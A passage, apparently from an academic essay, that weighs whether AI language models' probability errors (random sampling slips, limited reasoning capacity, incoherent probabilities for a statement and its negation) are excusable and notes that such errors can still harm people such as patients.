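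People who defend human rationality often say that an error was a slip, or that the task exceeded a person's memory or time. Models don't get tired, but software chooses their words partly at random, and an unlucky choice is a kind of slip. Averaging many answers should remove such errors, so Potash's results are consistent with slips for Claude Opus 5.5 but not for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Researchers can test whether limited capacity explains a model's errors by letting it reason more. It does explain the errors of the models whose updates in ProteinWorld became almost exactly right once they could reason. It doesn't seem to explain why models avoid the middle of the scale, because no model's median answer changed significantly when Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on 30 of their inferences. Limited capacity also can't excuse a model that is shown a statement and its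 negation together and gives them probabilities that sum to 0.53.

A failure can also have an excuse and still do harm, as Vranas argued about people. A patient treated on the basis of an incoherent probability may suffer whether the incoherence came from a random slip or a lasting conflict.
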